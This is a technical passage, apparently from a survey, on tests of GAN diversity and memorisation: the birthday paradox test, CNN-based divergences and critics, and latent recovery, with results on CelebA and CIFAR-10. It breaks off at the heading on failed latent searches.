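Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly above 50%. This seems too high until one counts the pairs. There are 253 of them, and each has a 1 in 365 chance of a match. The same reasoning applies to a generator that produces $N$ different images with equal probability. A batch of $s$ images contains $s(s-1)/2$ pairs, and the chance of at least one duplicate is about

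$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{s(s-1)}{2N}\right)$$

If half of all batches contain a duplicate, $N$ is about $s^2/(2\log 2)$, or $0.72\,s^2$. For batches of 400 images, this gives about 115,000. Arora and Zhang use a rougher rule, $N\approx s^2$, which gives 160,000.

Their test has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Use an automated measure of similarity to find the 20 or so most similar pairs.
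3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to see how often a batch of this size contains a duplicate.

The automated search is necessary because 400 images form 79,800 pairs, too many to check by eye. For portraits, which are centred and aligned, Arora and Zhang used pixel distance. For the more varied CIFAR-10 images, they used features from a small network they had trained to classify those images. A missed duplicate makes the generator seem more varied than it is, so they describe their estimates as upper bounds.

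### Results on faces and objects

Arora and Zhang tested three GANs trained on CelebA's 200,000 celebrity portraits: DCGAN, a mixture of three DCGANs (MIX+DCGAN), and ALI, which trains an extra network to recover the latent code from an image. The 2018 conference version has larger batch sizes, according to Manisha and Gujar.

| Version and model | Batch with a duplicate half the time | Estimate by $s^2$ | Estimate by the uniform formula |
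|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN | 400 | 160,000 | 115,000 |
| 2017, ALI | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 720,000 |
| 2018, DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN | 800 | 640,000 | 460,000 |
| 2018, ALI | 1,200 | 1,440,000 | 1,040,000 |

The 2017 figures suggest that DCGAN could produce fewer distinct faces than its training set contained, but the 2018 figures suggest it could produce many more, so the comparison with the training set is unreliable. ALI is more diverse than DCGAN in both versions, though both estimates of its diversity are tiny compared with the variety of possible human faces.

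Separate evidence also favours ALI. The lecture notes *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Aiylam, Alam and Wang, 2018) describe a study in which Santurkar, Schmidt and Mądry used a classifier to label generated images by attributes such as sex and smiling. ALI's images were spread almost evenly over four classes, while images from many other GANs were spread very unevenly.

Arora and Zhang tested a Stacked GAN on CIFAR-10, where it had the best Inception Score of any model at the time. It generates images of a requested class, so they tested each class separately.

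| Batch with a duplicate half the time | Classes | Estimate by the uniform formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | automobile, frog | 1,800 |
| 100 | cat, truck | 7,000 |
| 200 | horse | 29,000 |
| 300 | dog | 65,000 |
| 500 | aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 180,000 |

Each class has 5,000 training images, so only automobiles and frogs have an estimated diversity below the size of their training set. An average over all ten classes would have hidden the low diversity of these two.

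### Low diversity or memorisation?

The duplicate count alone cannot distinguish a generator that produces a limited range of new faces from one that has memorised its training set. If a generator reproduced 200,000 training portraits at random, half of all batches of about 530 images would contain a duplicate, which is close to the results for DCGAN.

Arora and Zhang therefore looked up the training images closest to the duplicates. In both CelebA and CIFAR-10, these were clearly different from the duplicates. They concluded that the GANs had low diversity but had not memorised their training data. This fits the theory, in which the small set of images that fools the discriminator need not include any training images.

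The conclusion holds for the duplicates they examined, but the evidence is weaker for the rest of the output. They looked up neighbours only for repeated images, and for faces they searched by pixel distance, which can miss a mirrored or shifted copy. The test also becomes less sensitive to replay as the training set grows. If a generator replayed the three million bedroom photographs in the LSUN collection, a batch would need about 2,050 images to contain a duplicate half the time.

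### Does a larger discriminator help?

The theory suggests that the number of images needed to fool a discriminator grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's parameter count. Arora and Zhang trained a series of DCGANs on CelebA, widening the discriminator from 16 to 128 channels in its first layer and keeping everything else fixed. The parameter count grows with the square of the width, so the largest discriminator had about 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Estimated diversity grew almost linearly with discriminator size at first, then levelled off. They called the experiment crude and suggested that further gains might require changing the network's depth as well.

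A later experiment in *PacGAN* (2017) did not show the same steady growth. The paper introduced a discriminator that judges several images from the same source at once, which makes a lack of variety easier to detect. Three reviewers voted on whether each batch of 1,024 generated faces contained a duplicate. The table compares DCGAN with a version whose discriminator sees two images at a time.

| Relative discriminator size | Batches with a duplicate, DCGAN | Batches with a duplicate, two images at a time |
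|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 0% |
| 16 | 86% | 0% |
| 25 | 65% | 17% |

DCGAN's rate of duplicates fell, rose and fell again as its discriminator grew. The stated number of batches is 20, though half of the percentages in the table are not multiples of 5% and so must come from a different number. With 20 batches, chance alone could easily move a rate by ten percentage points, but the rise from 42% to 86% is harder to explain by chance. The two discriminators in the top row have almost the same number of parameters, 273,000 and 274,000, so the discriminator's input matters as well as its size.

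Finding no duplicates gives only a lower bound on diversity. If 20 batches of 1,024 images contain no duplicates, the uniform formula implies, with 95% confidence, that there are at least 3.5 million distinct images.

### GANs with encoders

ALI's better results raised hopes that an encoder might prevent mode collapse. In *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (2018), Arora, Risteski and Zhang combined the birthday paradox test with a proof that an encoder is not guaranteed to do so. They had presented the proof a few months earlier in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017).

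In ALI and the closely related BiGAN, an encoder $E$ maps a real image $x$ to a latent code $E(x)$. The discriminator sees an image together with a code, and has to tell real images with their encodings from generated images with the codes that produced them:

$$\min_{G,E}\max_D\left|\,\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(D(x,E(x)))]-\mathbb{E}_z[\phi(D(G(z),z))]\,\right|$$

Ideally, the encoder and generator become inverses of each other, and the code describes meaningful features of the image, such as pose or hair colour.

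The earlier low-support argument doesn't apply directly, because it doesn't specify what the encoder should do. The encoder must also be smaller than the discriminator, or the discriminator could not check the encoder's output. Arora, Risteski and Zhang get around this by assuming that real images contain a little random noise at fixed positions. With a 100-number code and a 64 × 64 colour image, for example, noise would replace about one in 122 of the image's 12,288 numbers, which a viewer would hardly notice.

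The encoder returns this noise as the code. The generator stores $m$ real images and divides the space of codes into $m$ equally probable blocks, one for each image. Given a code $z$, it finds the block that contains $z$, takes that block's image and writes $z$ into the noise positions. Encoding the result gives back $z$, so the pair passes any check that the encoder undoes the generator, even though the code carries no information about the picture.

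If one averages over all possible choices of stored images, the discriminator sees exactly the same distribution of images and codes in both cases. Arora, Risteski and Zhang then show that most single choices come close to this average for every discriminator with fewer than $p$ parameters. The difference stays below $\varepsilon$ if the generator stores

$$m=\frac{p\,\Delta^2\log^2(p\,\Delta L L_\phi/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

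images, where $\Delta$, $L$ and $L_\phi$ are the same limits as in the bound for ordinary GANs. With a million parameters, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the other three set to 1, this is about 26 billion images. The theorem proves that such a solution exists, but not that training would find it. Nor does it explain why ALI's estimated diversity was only about a million.

### Uneven probabilities

The uniform formula assumes that all images are equally likely. In general, the test estimates $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability that two random outputs match. For a generator with $N$ possible images, $q$ is the sum of their squared probabilities, so $1/q$ equals $N$ if the images are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that returns one particular image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A batch of 20 would have a 61% chance of containing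 that image at least twice, so the $s^2$ rule would give an estimate of a few hundred images.

Their experiment with LSUN bedrooms came close to this case. The five most similar pairs of DCGAN samples all showed the same corrupted noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 images. At that rate, half of all batches of 35 would contain the pattern twice, and the rule would give an estimate of about 1,200 distinct images. Yet the most similar pairs without the pattern did not look alike. Arora and Zhang reasonably regard such unevenness as a training failure in its own right, but fixing one recurring defect is a different task from widening a generator's whole range.

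They also prove two bounds for unequal probabilities. The first concerns a set of $N$ images that together account for a share $\rho$ of the output. A batch of $s$ then contains a duplicate with a probability of at least about

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{s^2\rho^2}{2N}\right)$$

(Arora and Zhang use $\rho$ instead of $\rho^2$, because their proof treats every sample as if it came from the set. The difference is small when $\rho$ is close to 1.) If 100,000 images make up 90% of the output, at least about 48% of batches of 400 will contain a duplicate.

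The second bound is an upper bound on $1/q$. If half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate, $1/q$ is at most about 115,500. Arora and Zhang then derive a limit on how many images make up nearly all of the output, but this step requires those images to be about equally likely. The limit fails for a generator with one very common image and an enormous number of rare ones.

### What counts as a duplicate

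Aiylam and colleagues think a more serious problem is that a GAN's output is continuous. Two random latent codes almost never give exactly the same image, so the support is infinite and the result depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. If the outputs vary smoothly in ten independent directions, halving the permitted distance between duplicates reduces the number of matching pairs by a factor of about 1,000 and raises the estimated diversity by the same factor.

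The test's result depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. CelebA contains pictures of about 11,000 people, so roughly half of all batches of 125 real portraits would include the same person twice. A judge who counted two pictures of the same person as duplicates would find the real data less diverse than DCGAN's output. Showing the same judges batches of held-out photographs would provide a baseline, but Arora and Zhang did not report one.

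Judging whether two samples are duplicates also requires sharp images. Arora and Zhang could not get a clear result for a variational autoencoder trained on CelebA because the eyes, hair and mouths in its samples were too blurry to compare. When they tried DCGAN on CIFAR-10, the most similar pairs were mostly shapeless blobs. The test therefore works best on models that produce realistic images, and cannot fairly compare them with models that produce blurrier ones.

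### Automating the judgement

Izutov (2018), in *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs*, partly automated the test with FaceNet, a face recognition network, which picked out the most similar pairs for a person to check. More than half of batches of 250 generated faces contained duplicates. By the $s^2$ rule, this suggests that the generator can produce about 60,000 distinct faces, three times the number of training images (20,000). Izutov compares this ratio with 0.8 for DCGAN and 5 for ALI, but the ratio is high because the training set is small. The estimate of 60,000 is less than half of Arora and Zhang's 2017 estimate for DCGAN.

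One can remove the human judge altogether by counting any pair closer than a fixed distance as a duplicate. *GAIT* (2019) compares this version with a measure based on entropy. For a sample of $n$ points $x_i$ and a kernel $k$ that equals 1 for identical points, the effective number of distinct points is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n k(x_i,x_j)\right)\right)$$

Suppose the points form six equal, well-separated clusters, and the kernel is close to 1 within a cluster and close to 0 between clusters. Each point then has an average similarity of about 1/6 to the sample, and the formula gives about 6. On 1,000 points from a mixture of six Gaussians, both methods gave similar results. The entropy measure levelled off near six over a range of bandwidths, so a suitable bandwidth can be chosen without human judgement.

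Faces do not fall into such neat clusters, so there may be no natural bandwidth for them. The entropy measure also cannot exceed the number of points in the sample, because each point's similarity to itself contributes $1/n$ to its average. With 400 images, its estimate cannot exceed 400, whereas the birthday paradox test can estimate a stock of more than 100,000.

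## Neural network divergences measured on held-out data

A generator that only replayed its training set would beat a well-trained GAN on the scores that GAN papers most often report. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) showed this in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* by training a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and then scoring the training set as if another generator had produced it. The training set had an Inception Score of 11.3, against 6.49 for the GAN (higher is better), and an FID of 5.63, against 38.6 for the GAN (lower is better), even though they computed FID on held-out test images. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) later found in *Feature Likelihood Divergence* that a "copycat" that returns CIFAR-10 training images still had a better test FID than state-of-the-art models.

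Gulrajani and colleagues were mainly concerned with benchmarks, because researchers design new models to do well on them. They proposed that a useful model should at least beat memorisation. If $p$ is the real distribution, $q$ the generator's distribution and $\hat p_{\text{train}}$ the distribution that picks training images at random, the criterion is

$$D(p,q) < D(p,\hat p_{\text{train}})$$

where $D$ is the distance that the score estimates. They note that Cornish and colleagues had suggested essentially the same criterion in 2018. It applies only where copies are useless. Someone who trains a generative model to learn good image features, for example, may not mind if it memorises.

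### Why a small sample cannot reveal missing diversity

Whether any model can meet the criterion depends on $D$. Suppose that $m$ generated images are always enough to estimate $D$ to within $\varepsilon$. Take a good generator $q_{\text{good}}$, and a bad one $q_{\text{bad}}$ that replays $m^2$ of the good one's images at random. As in Gretton and colleagues' example, a batch of $m$ replayed images often contains no repeats, and it could then equally well have come from the good generator. The estimate from such a batch has to lie within $\varepsilon$ of both true distances, so

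$$\left|D(p,q_{\text{good}})-D(p,q_{\text{bad}})\right| < 2\varepsilon$$

Suppose the good generator is the real distribution and the bad one only replays $N$ training images. If $\sqrt N$ images are enough to estimate a score to within $\varepsilon$, the bad generator scores within $2\varepsilon$ of the real distribution, and a model with any visible flaws is unlikely to score better. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt N$ is about 224.

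A score can penalise memorisation only if it needs a large sample, but needing one does not guarantee that it will. Researchers typically compute FID from 50,000 images, far more than 224, yet the training set still scores best by a wide margin because FID compares only means and covariances.

A score can also need too many images, as the Wasserstein distance does in high dimensions. Gulrajani and colleagues cite evidence that estimates of this distance also systematically favour models that produce blurry images. They aimed for a score between these extremes. A GAN can generate 50 million images in a reasonable time, a thousand times the number in the CIFAR-10 training set. Even that many could not show whether a model covers every possible photograph, but Gulrajani and colleagues argue that this does not matter in practice because any use of the model will also involve a limited number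 of samples.

### How the CNN divergence works

A neural network divergence turns the neural net distance of Arora and colleagues into a score. The tester trains a new network, the critic, to separate real from generated images, and uses its final loss to measure how different they are. Gulrajani and colleagues' version is the CNN divergence, named after its convolutional neural network. The critic $f$ has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with just over a million parameters in total, and gives each 32 × 32 image a single number. It trains on the WGAN-GP objective, which it tries to maximise:

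$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\left[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|_2-1)^2\right]$$

The first two terms reward the critic for giving real images higher values than generated ones. The third, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at random points $\hat x$ between real and generated images, so that the critic cannot raise the objective by scaling up all its outputs. The objective still distinguishes between generators when the critic can separate all real images from all generated ones, whereas classification accuracy would be 100% for every such generator.

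The critic trains for 100,000 steps, with 256 generated images in each, or 25.6 million in total. A GAN produces new images for every step, but a generator that replays 50,000 training images would show each one about 512 times, so the critic could learn them individually and assign them low values. The divergence penalises a limited range of images through this overfitting, which a classifier two-sample test tries to avoid. A larger critic can learn more images, so the tester can adjust the penalty by changing the critic's size.

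On CIFAR-10, the CNN divergence from the test set was 12.9 for the GAN and 14.7 for the replayed training set, so the GAN did better than memorisation. The divergence from the training set was 12.8 for the GAN and 0.0002 for the replayed images. Complete memorisation therefore gives a gap of 14.7 between the test and training scores, while the GAN's gap was only 0.1. Few of the tests described so far include a check of how memorisation would score, although this one covers only complete memorisation.

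Gulrajani and colleagues then measured how many training images a model would have to memorise to score better than a GAN. They trained a WGAN-GP on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels and compared its scores with those of random subsets of the training set.

| Score | Memorised images needed to beat the GAN |
|---|---|
| Inception Score | 32 |
| FID | 1,024 |
| CNN divergence, small critic | 32,768 |
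| CNN divergence, standard critic | more than 1,000,000 |

The small critic has a quarter as many channels in each layer, so it has about 66,000 parameters. Its much lower threshold agrees with the theory, in which the number of images needed to fool a discriminator grows with its parameter count.

The last row is hard to interpret. A million real photographs, each repeated about 25 times, are close to an unlimited supply of new ones. If they still score worse than the GAN, either the critic can recognise images after 25 repetitions, or the score would rank the GAN above the real distribution. The second would be a serious defect, and ruling it out would require scoring a perfect generator, using either 25 million new photographs or unlimited artificial data.

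The CNN divergence also revealed overfitting. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a GAN with 18 million parameters on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Every 2,000 steps they trained three critics from scratch, 300 in all, two against separate sets of 10,000 held-out images and one against 10,000 training images. All three divergences fell throughout training, but the one measured against training images was substantially lower. The generator was fitting its training images more closely than new ones, though it kept improving on both. Because the three sets were the same size, the gap cannot be explained by the critics memorising one set more easily than another. Xu and colleagues had found almost no gap for GANs trained on as few as 2,000 faces, but their scores used only 2,000 generated images.

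### The independent critic

Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, had already used a critic to look for overfitting. Working mainly with CelebA portraits, they trained invertible generators, whose likelihood can be computed exactly, either by maximum likelihood or as Wasserstein GANs.

They also trained an independent critic $f$, whose gradients never reached the generator, to give high values to validation images and low values to generated ones. They then applied it to a set $X$ of images that it had not trained on:

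$$\hat W(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}f(x)-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}f(y)$$

where $Y$ is a set of generated images. If the critic's values average 0.9 on test images, 0.7 on training images and 0.2 on generated images, the estimated distance is 0.7 from the test set but only 0.5 from the training set. Since the critic trained on neither set, this difference suggests that the generated images have more in common with the training images.

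Danihelka and colleagues found such a difference for both kinds of generator. For those trained as GANs, the exact likelihood did not reveal it, because the curves for training and validation images overlapped. Both curves were also worse than the likelihood under a uniform distribution. As with ordinary GANs, nearly all the probability lay close to a thin surface that does not include real photographs. The usual check for overfitting can therefore fail even when a GAN has a computable likelihood.

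Gulrajani and colleagues object that Danihelka and colleagues' procedure treats validation images differently from training and test images, which makes its bias hard to analyse. This is a problem when comparing the training or test set with the validation set, but less so when comparing the training and test sets with each other. Two other papers from 2017 adopted the independent critic. *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks* added a check on whether the critic itself had overfitted to the validation images, and *Many Paths to Equilibrium* used the critic to assess both overfitting and image quality.

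The critic that a Wasserstein GAN trains alongside its generator cannot replace a separately trained one. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), which introduced WGAN-GP, reported that when training used only 1,000 MNIST digits, the gap between the critic's losses on training and validation images grew. This suggests that the critic had overfitted and no longer measured the distance accurately.

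Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that the original discriminator's estimate on CIFAR-10 test images fluctuated around zero, as a random discriminator's would. The generator had still learned to produce reasonable images from that discriminator. Separately trained discriminators gave similar results on training and test images.

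To look for overfitting in the generator, Adlam and colleagues split each dataset in half and trained the GAN on one half, which had 25,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 45,000 for CelebA. They then trained new discriminators to compare the GAN's output with each half. They kept the generator's size fixed and varied the original discriminator's width from 8 to 256 channels. They expected a generator much larger than its discriminator to overfit, but it did not. The only gap they noticed between the halves, on CIFAR-10 with 8 channels, disappeared when they measured it with a 64-channel discriminator. However, each new discriminator trained on only as many generated images as real ones, and the test included no planted copies, so its sensitivity to copying is unknown.

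### Small test sets, and a possible advantage for GANs

The CNN divergence needs millions of both real and generated images, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. The critic trains on each of them about 2,560 times, so it can memorise them, which raises every model's score. Gulrajani and colleagues hoped that this bias would leave the ranking of models unchanged. They trained 64 GANs with random settings on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and scored each GAN twice, once against 10,000 held-out images and once against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated.

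Much smaller test sets are riskier. *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training* (Im, Ma and colleagues, 2018) compared critics that used 300 validation images with critics that used 90,000. The two sets of critics gave the same result 88% of the time with a least-squares objective. This fell to 55%, barely more than chance, with a Wasserstein objective, the type that the CNN divergence uses.

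A score based on a critic might also favour models that were trained against one. Im and colleagues trained GANs on three objectives and scored them with critics trained on the same objectives. The critics did not favour GANs trained on their own objective. A least-squares GAN had the best score on CIFAR-10 even under the Wasserstein critic, and a Wasserstein GAN had the best score on bedroom photographs under the least-squares critic. All the models were GANs, so the results do not show that critics score other types of model fairly.

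Gulrajani and colleagues compared different types of generative model on CIFAR-10, including PixelCNN++, which generates an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder. PixelCNN++ is trained by maximising the likelihood of the data, and the variational autoencoder by maximising a lower bound on that likelihood.

| Source of images | CNN divergence from the test set |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 12.97 |
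| Replayed training set | 14.62 |
| PixelCNN++ | 16.17 |
| Variational autoencoder | 18.11 |

Only the GAN scored better than memorisation. Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge that this may simply be because its training objective is so similar to the score. The selection of models also helped the GAN, because they reported the best of 64 GANs with randomly chosen settings but the best of only 10 models of each other type, all with their creators' settings.

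Critics' rankings of realism closely match people's. Im and colleagues asked five volunteers which of two sets of 100 generated images looked more realistic. The Wasserstein critic's ranking matched theirs on 128 of 131 pairs, or 98%, compared with 86% for the Inception Score and 83% for MMD. However, the volunteers judged only realism, and copies of training images would have looked perfectly realistic to them.

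Gulrajani and colleagues warn that the score can also change with the software framework or even the driver version, so all studies would have to use the same code. With fixed code, the score was stable across fifty evaluations of one GAN against the CIFAR-10 training set, with a mean of 5.51 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Yet their main CIFAR-10 experiment gave a score of 12.8 against the training set. They do not explain the difference, which could come from a weaker GAN or fewer reference images, but such differences would make scores from separate papers hard to compare.

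### Noise that passes for diversity

The critic detects memorisation through repeated images, so a generator could escape by making every copy slightly different. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, tested this on MNIST with a generator that picks a stored training image $x$ and adds noise:

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon u$$

where each entry of $u$ is a random number between −1 and 1. They stored between 1,000 and 60,000 digits, raised $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1, and generated new noisy copies throughout the critic's training, as Gulrajani and colleagues recommend. More noise made the images worse but improved the score. At $\epsilon=1$, when the digits were very noisy but still recognisable, 1,000 stored digits scored much better than all 60,000 without noise. The critic also gave 10,000 and 60,000 noisy digits the same score.

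This experiment shows that a neural network divergence can reward memorisation, but it does not show that all of them do. Its critic was a fully connected network trained for 20,000 steps, whereas the CNN divergence uses a convolutional network. Real MNIST digits have an almost entirely black border, which the noise fills with static, so a capable critic should have separated the two sets easily. This critic did not, which suggests a weakness in this particular network. A convolutional critic might be better at detecting static, though perhaps not subtler changes such as small shifts.

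Thanh-Tung and Tran's remedy is to generate a fixed set of images once and train the critic on that set alone. With 60,000 noisy digits, adding more noise then worsened the score, as it should. But the remedy loses much of the benefit of a large sample, because a critic trained on only 60,000 generated images can memorise them whether or not the generator could have produced a million others.

They also trained actual GANs on subsets of MNIST and scored each one using both a fixed set of samples and a continuous supply. The fixed sets scored only slightly worse, so these GANs were gaining little from noise. The trick is therefore more of a risk for public benchmarks, where people may look for ways to win, than for tests of ordinary GANs.

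As a more robust alternative, Thanh-Tung and Tran add a measure of the generator's complexity to the divergence. They move at constant speed between two random latent codes and record the greatest speed at which the output changes. Memorisation raises this speed, because the output then jumps from one stored image to the next. The combined score for a generator $G$ is

$$\alpha\,D(\text{training set},\text{generated set}) + \mathbb{E}[s_{\max}]$$

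where $s_{\max}$ is the maximum speed along a path, averaged over pairs of codes. Copying lowers the first term but raises the second. The balance depends on the weight $\alpha$, and they had no method for choosing it.

### Use since 2020

Neural network divergences have not replaced FID. Gulrajani and colleagues released their code but presented the CNN divergence as a testbed rather than a new standard. Borji described it in a 2021 review of GAN scores. In 2022, Bai and colleagues listed it among measures of memorisation but used FID and a data-copying score for their own GANs. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) surveys GANs trained on little data, where memorisation is a particular risk, and lists FID and the Inception Score among the common metrics. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) also reports its main results in FID.

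Each evaluation requires training a network on millions of generated images. This is practical for a GAN but slow for a diffusion model, which runs a network many times to make one image. In *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a neural network divergence on diffusion models trained on between 64 and 65,536 images from another diffusion model. Only the models trained on few images memorised them, yet the divergence was the same for 256 training images as for 65,536. They judged it unreliable for diffusion models. However, they used only 50,000 generated images per model, about a five-hundredth of what the CNN divergence uses. With so few images, a critic may be able to memorise a varied model's output almost as easily as a copying model's, which would explain the result.

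## Latent recovery: searching the generator for training images

A CNN divergence requires training a new network on millions of generated images. In 2019, Webster and colleagues proposed latent recovery, a test that needs only the generator and a few thousand real photographs. It reverses the usual search for neighbours by starting from a photograph and looking for the closest image the generator can produce. A generator that has memorised its training set should match training photographs more closely than held-out ones.

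### Finding the closest image a generator can make

For a real image $y$, the search looks for the latent code

$$z^\star(y) \in \arg\min_z \|\phi(G(z))-\phi(y)\|_2^2$$

In most of the experiments, $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, so the distance is measured between pixel values. $\phi$ can also be a mask that keeps one part of the image, or a network that computes features.

Suppose a toy generator turns a number $z$ into the two-pixel image $(z, 2z)$. For the target $(3, 1)$, the squared distance is $(z-3)^2+(2z-1)^2$, which is smallest at $z=1$. The closest output is therefore $(1, 2)$, and the recovery error is 5. For the target $(1, 2)$, the error is zero because the generator can produce that image.

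With a deep network nobody can solve for $z$ directly, so the search improves a guess:

1. Draw a random latent code and generate its image.
2. Compute the squared distance from that image to the target.
3. Work backwards through the generator to find how each number in the code affects the distance.
4. Change the code to reduce the distance, and repeat.

Webster and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the error from the last few gradients, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. A successful search took about 50 iterations, compared with the 500 used in earlier work with gradient descent. When they compared features from an image classifier instead of pixels, the recovered images looked the same or worse, and the statistical results did not change.

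### Earlier work on inverting generators

Creswell and Bharath described a search of this kind in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016). They pointed out that several codes may produce the same image, particularly if the generator has collapsed. Their 2018 paper of the same title used the error remaining after the search to compare GANs. In *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Lipton and Tripathi recovered the original code of a DCGAN output in all 1,000 experiments.

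A real photograph has no original code, so only the remaining error matters. Metz and colleagues had measured this error on training images. Xiang and Li (2017), in *On the Effects of Batch and Weight Normalization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used held-out images instead, because a generator could do well on training images by memorising them. They ran 2,000 search steps for each of 2,000 CelebA portraits. They could not find L-BFGS settings that worked for all their models, so they used a simpler gradient method.

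Webster and colleagues compared the recovery errors for training and held-out images. The held-out error alone measures how well a generator covers new images, but a high error could come from memorisation, mode collapse or underfitting.

ALI and BiGAN don't need this search, because they train an encoder alongside the GAN that predicts the latent code directly. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) notes that the predicted codes often lose important content, and that this approach can't be applied to a GAN that is already trained. *Inverse mapping of face GANs* (2020) trains the encoder after the GAN, and on generated faces it runs about a thousand times faster than a gradient search.

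### The median recovery error and its gap

Webster and colleagues summarise the errors on a set of images $Y$ by their median, which a few failed searches hardly affect:

$$\text{MRE}_G(Y) = \operatorname{median}_{y\in Y}\;\min_z\|y-G(z)\|_2^2$$

They then divide the difference between the held-out and training medians by the held-out median:

$$\text{MRE-gap}_G = \frac{\text{MRE}_G(\text{held-out})-\text{MRE}_G(\text{training})}{\text{MRE}_G(\text{held-out})}$$

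A gap of zero means the generator matches both sets equally well, and a gap near 100% means it reproduces training images almost perfectly but not held-out ones. One of their models, GLO-128, had a median error of 0.000994 on training images and 0.0330 on held-out ones. Its gap is (0.0330 − 0.000994) / 0.0330, or 97%.

Webster and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to decide whether a difference could be due to chance. For every error level, the test compares the share of training images with an error at or below that level to the same share for held-out images. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. For example, if 60% of training images but 35% of held-out images have an error at or below 0.03, the statistic is at least 0.25. The researchers counted a p-value below 1% as overfitting and also highlighted gaps above 10%.

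### Results on faces and other images

They tested three GANs: DCGAN; PGGAN, which learns to make small images first and then larger ones; and a network they call MESCH, whose training penalises steep slopes in the discriminator. For comparison, they tested two kinds of model that are trained directly to reproduce training images. GLO (generative latent optimisation) has no discriminator. It assigns each training image a fixed random code and trains the generator to turn the code into the image. AEGAN combines a GAN with an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image to a code and the generator rebuilds the image from that code.

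The table gives the results on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality set of celebrity portraits.

| Model | Training images | Median error, training | Median error, held-out | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| MESCH | 26,000 | 0.0340 | 0.0343 | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| PGGAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 97% | about 0 |
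| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | 76% | about 0 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 18% | $2\times10^{-18}$ |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 3.7% | 0.21 |
| AEGAN | 128 | 0.0154 | 0.157 | 90% | about 0 |
| AEGAN | 1,024 | 0.0852 | 0.116 | 27% | about 0 |
| AEGAN | 8,192 | 0.0742 | 0.0884 | 16% | $3\times10^{-27}$ |
| AEGAN | 26,000 | 0.0996 | 0.101 | 1.9% | 0.13 |

Webster and colleagues concluded that overfitting was undetectable in pure GANs, in contrast with models trained to reconstruct images. But the comparison did not control for training set size. They could not train good GANs on a few hundred images, so they tested GANs only on large training sets. At 26,000 portraits, none of the five models had a detectable gap. The table is good evidence that more data reduces overfitting, but not that the adversarial objective prevents it.

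One comparison at equal size suggests that the objective may have an effect. A plain autoencoder trained on 8,192 portraits had a gap of 76%, against 16% for AEGAN. However, AEGAN's median reconstruction error on its training images was also about nine times as high.

The search's error on the GANs' own outputs can be used to estimate how large a gap memorisation would have caused. The median error was 0.0037 for DCGAN and about 0.018 for MESCH and PGGAN. If these GANs had stored their whole training set, and the search had found the stored portraits as easily as it found random outputs, the gap would have been about 93% for DCGAN and just under 50% for the other two. Gaps of 1% or 2% are therefore strong evidence against wholesale memorisation.

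An early version of the paper also covers CycleGAN, which translates images from one domain to another and back. Webster and colleagues measured how closely the round trip reproduced the original. For a model that translated between men's and women's faces, the gap was 48% with 256 training images and 26% with 4,096. For one that translated between summer and winter photographs of Yosemite, it was 37% with 256 images and 38% with 512.

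The tests of the autoencoders, AEGAN and CycleGAN, skipped the latent search and used the models' own encoders. A gap between training and held-out errors may therefore come from the encoder rather than the generator. An encoder that gives good codes only for its training images will lead to large errors on held-out images, even if the generator could have produced those images from other codes. Running the search on AEGAN's generator would have distinguished between the two explanations.

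The GLO models' FID scores barely differed between training and held-out images, even though the recovered images differed visibly. A GLO model trained on 256 portraits reproduced its training images almost exactly but returned blurry versions of the held-out ones.

A generator might store parts of photographs without storing any whole one. To check, Webster and colleagues used a mask as $\phi$ and searched for PGGAN outputs that matched only the eyes or only the mouth. They detected no local overfitting, with p-values of 0.054 for the eyes and 0.69 for the mouth, though the result for the eyes is close to the conventional 5% level. PGGAN also filled in missing parts of training portraits with plausible features in the right pose, but the completed face usually looked like someone else.

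### When the search fails

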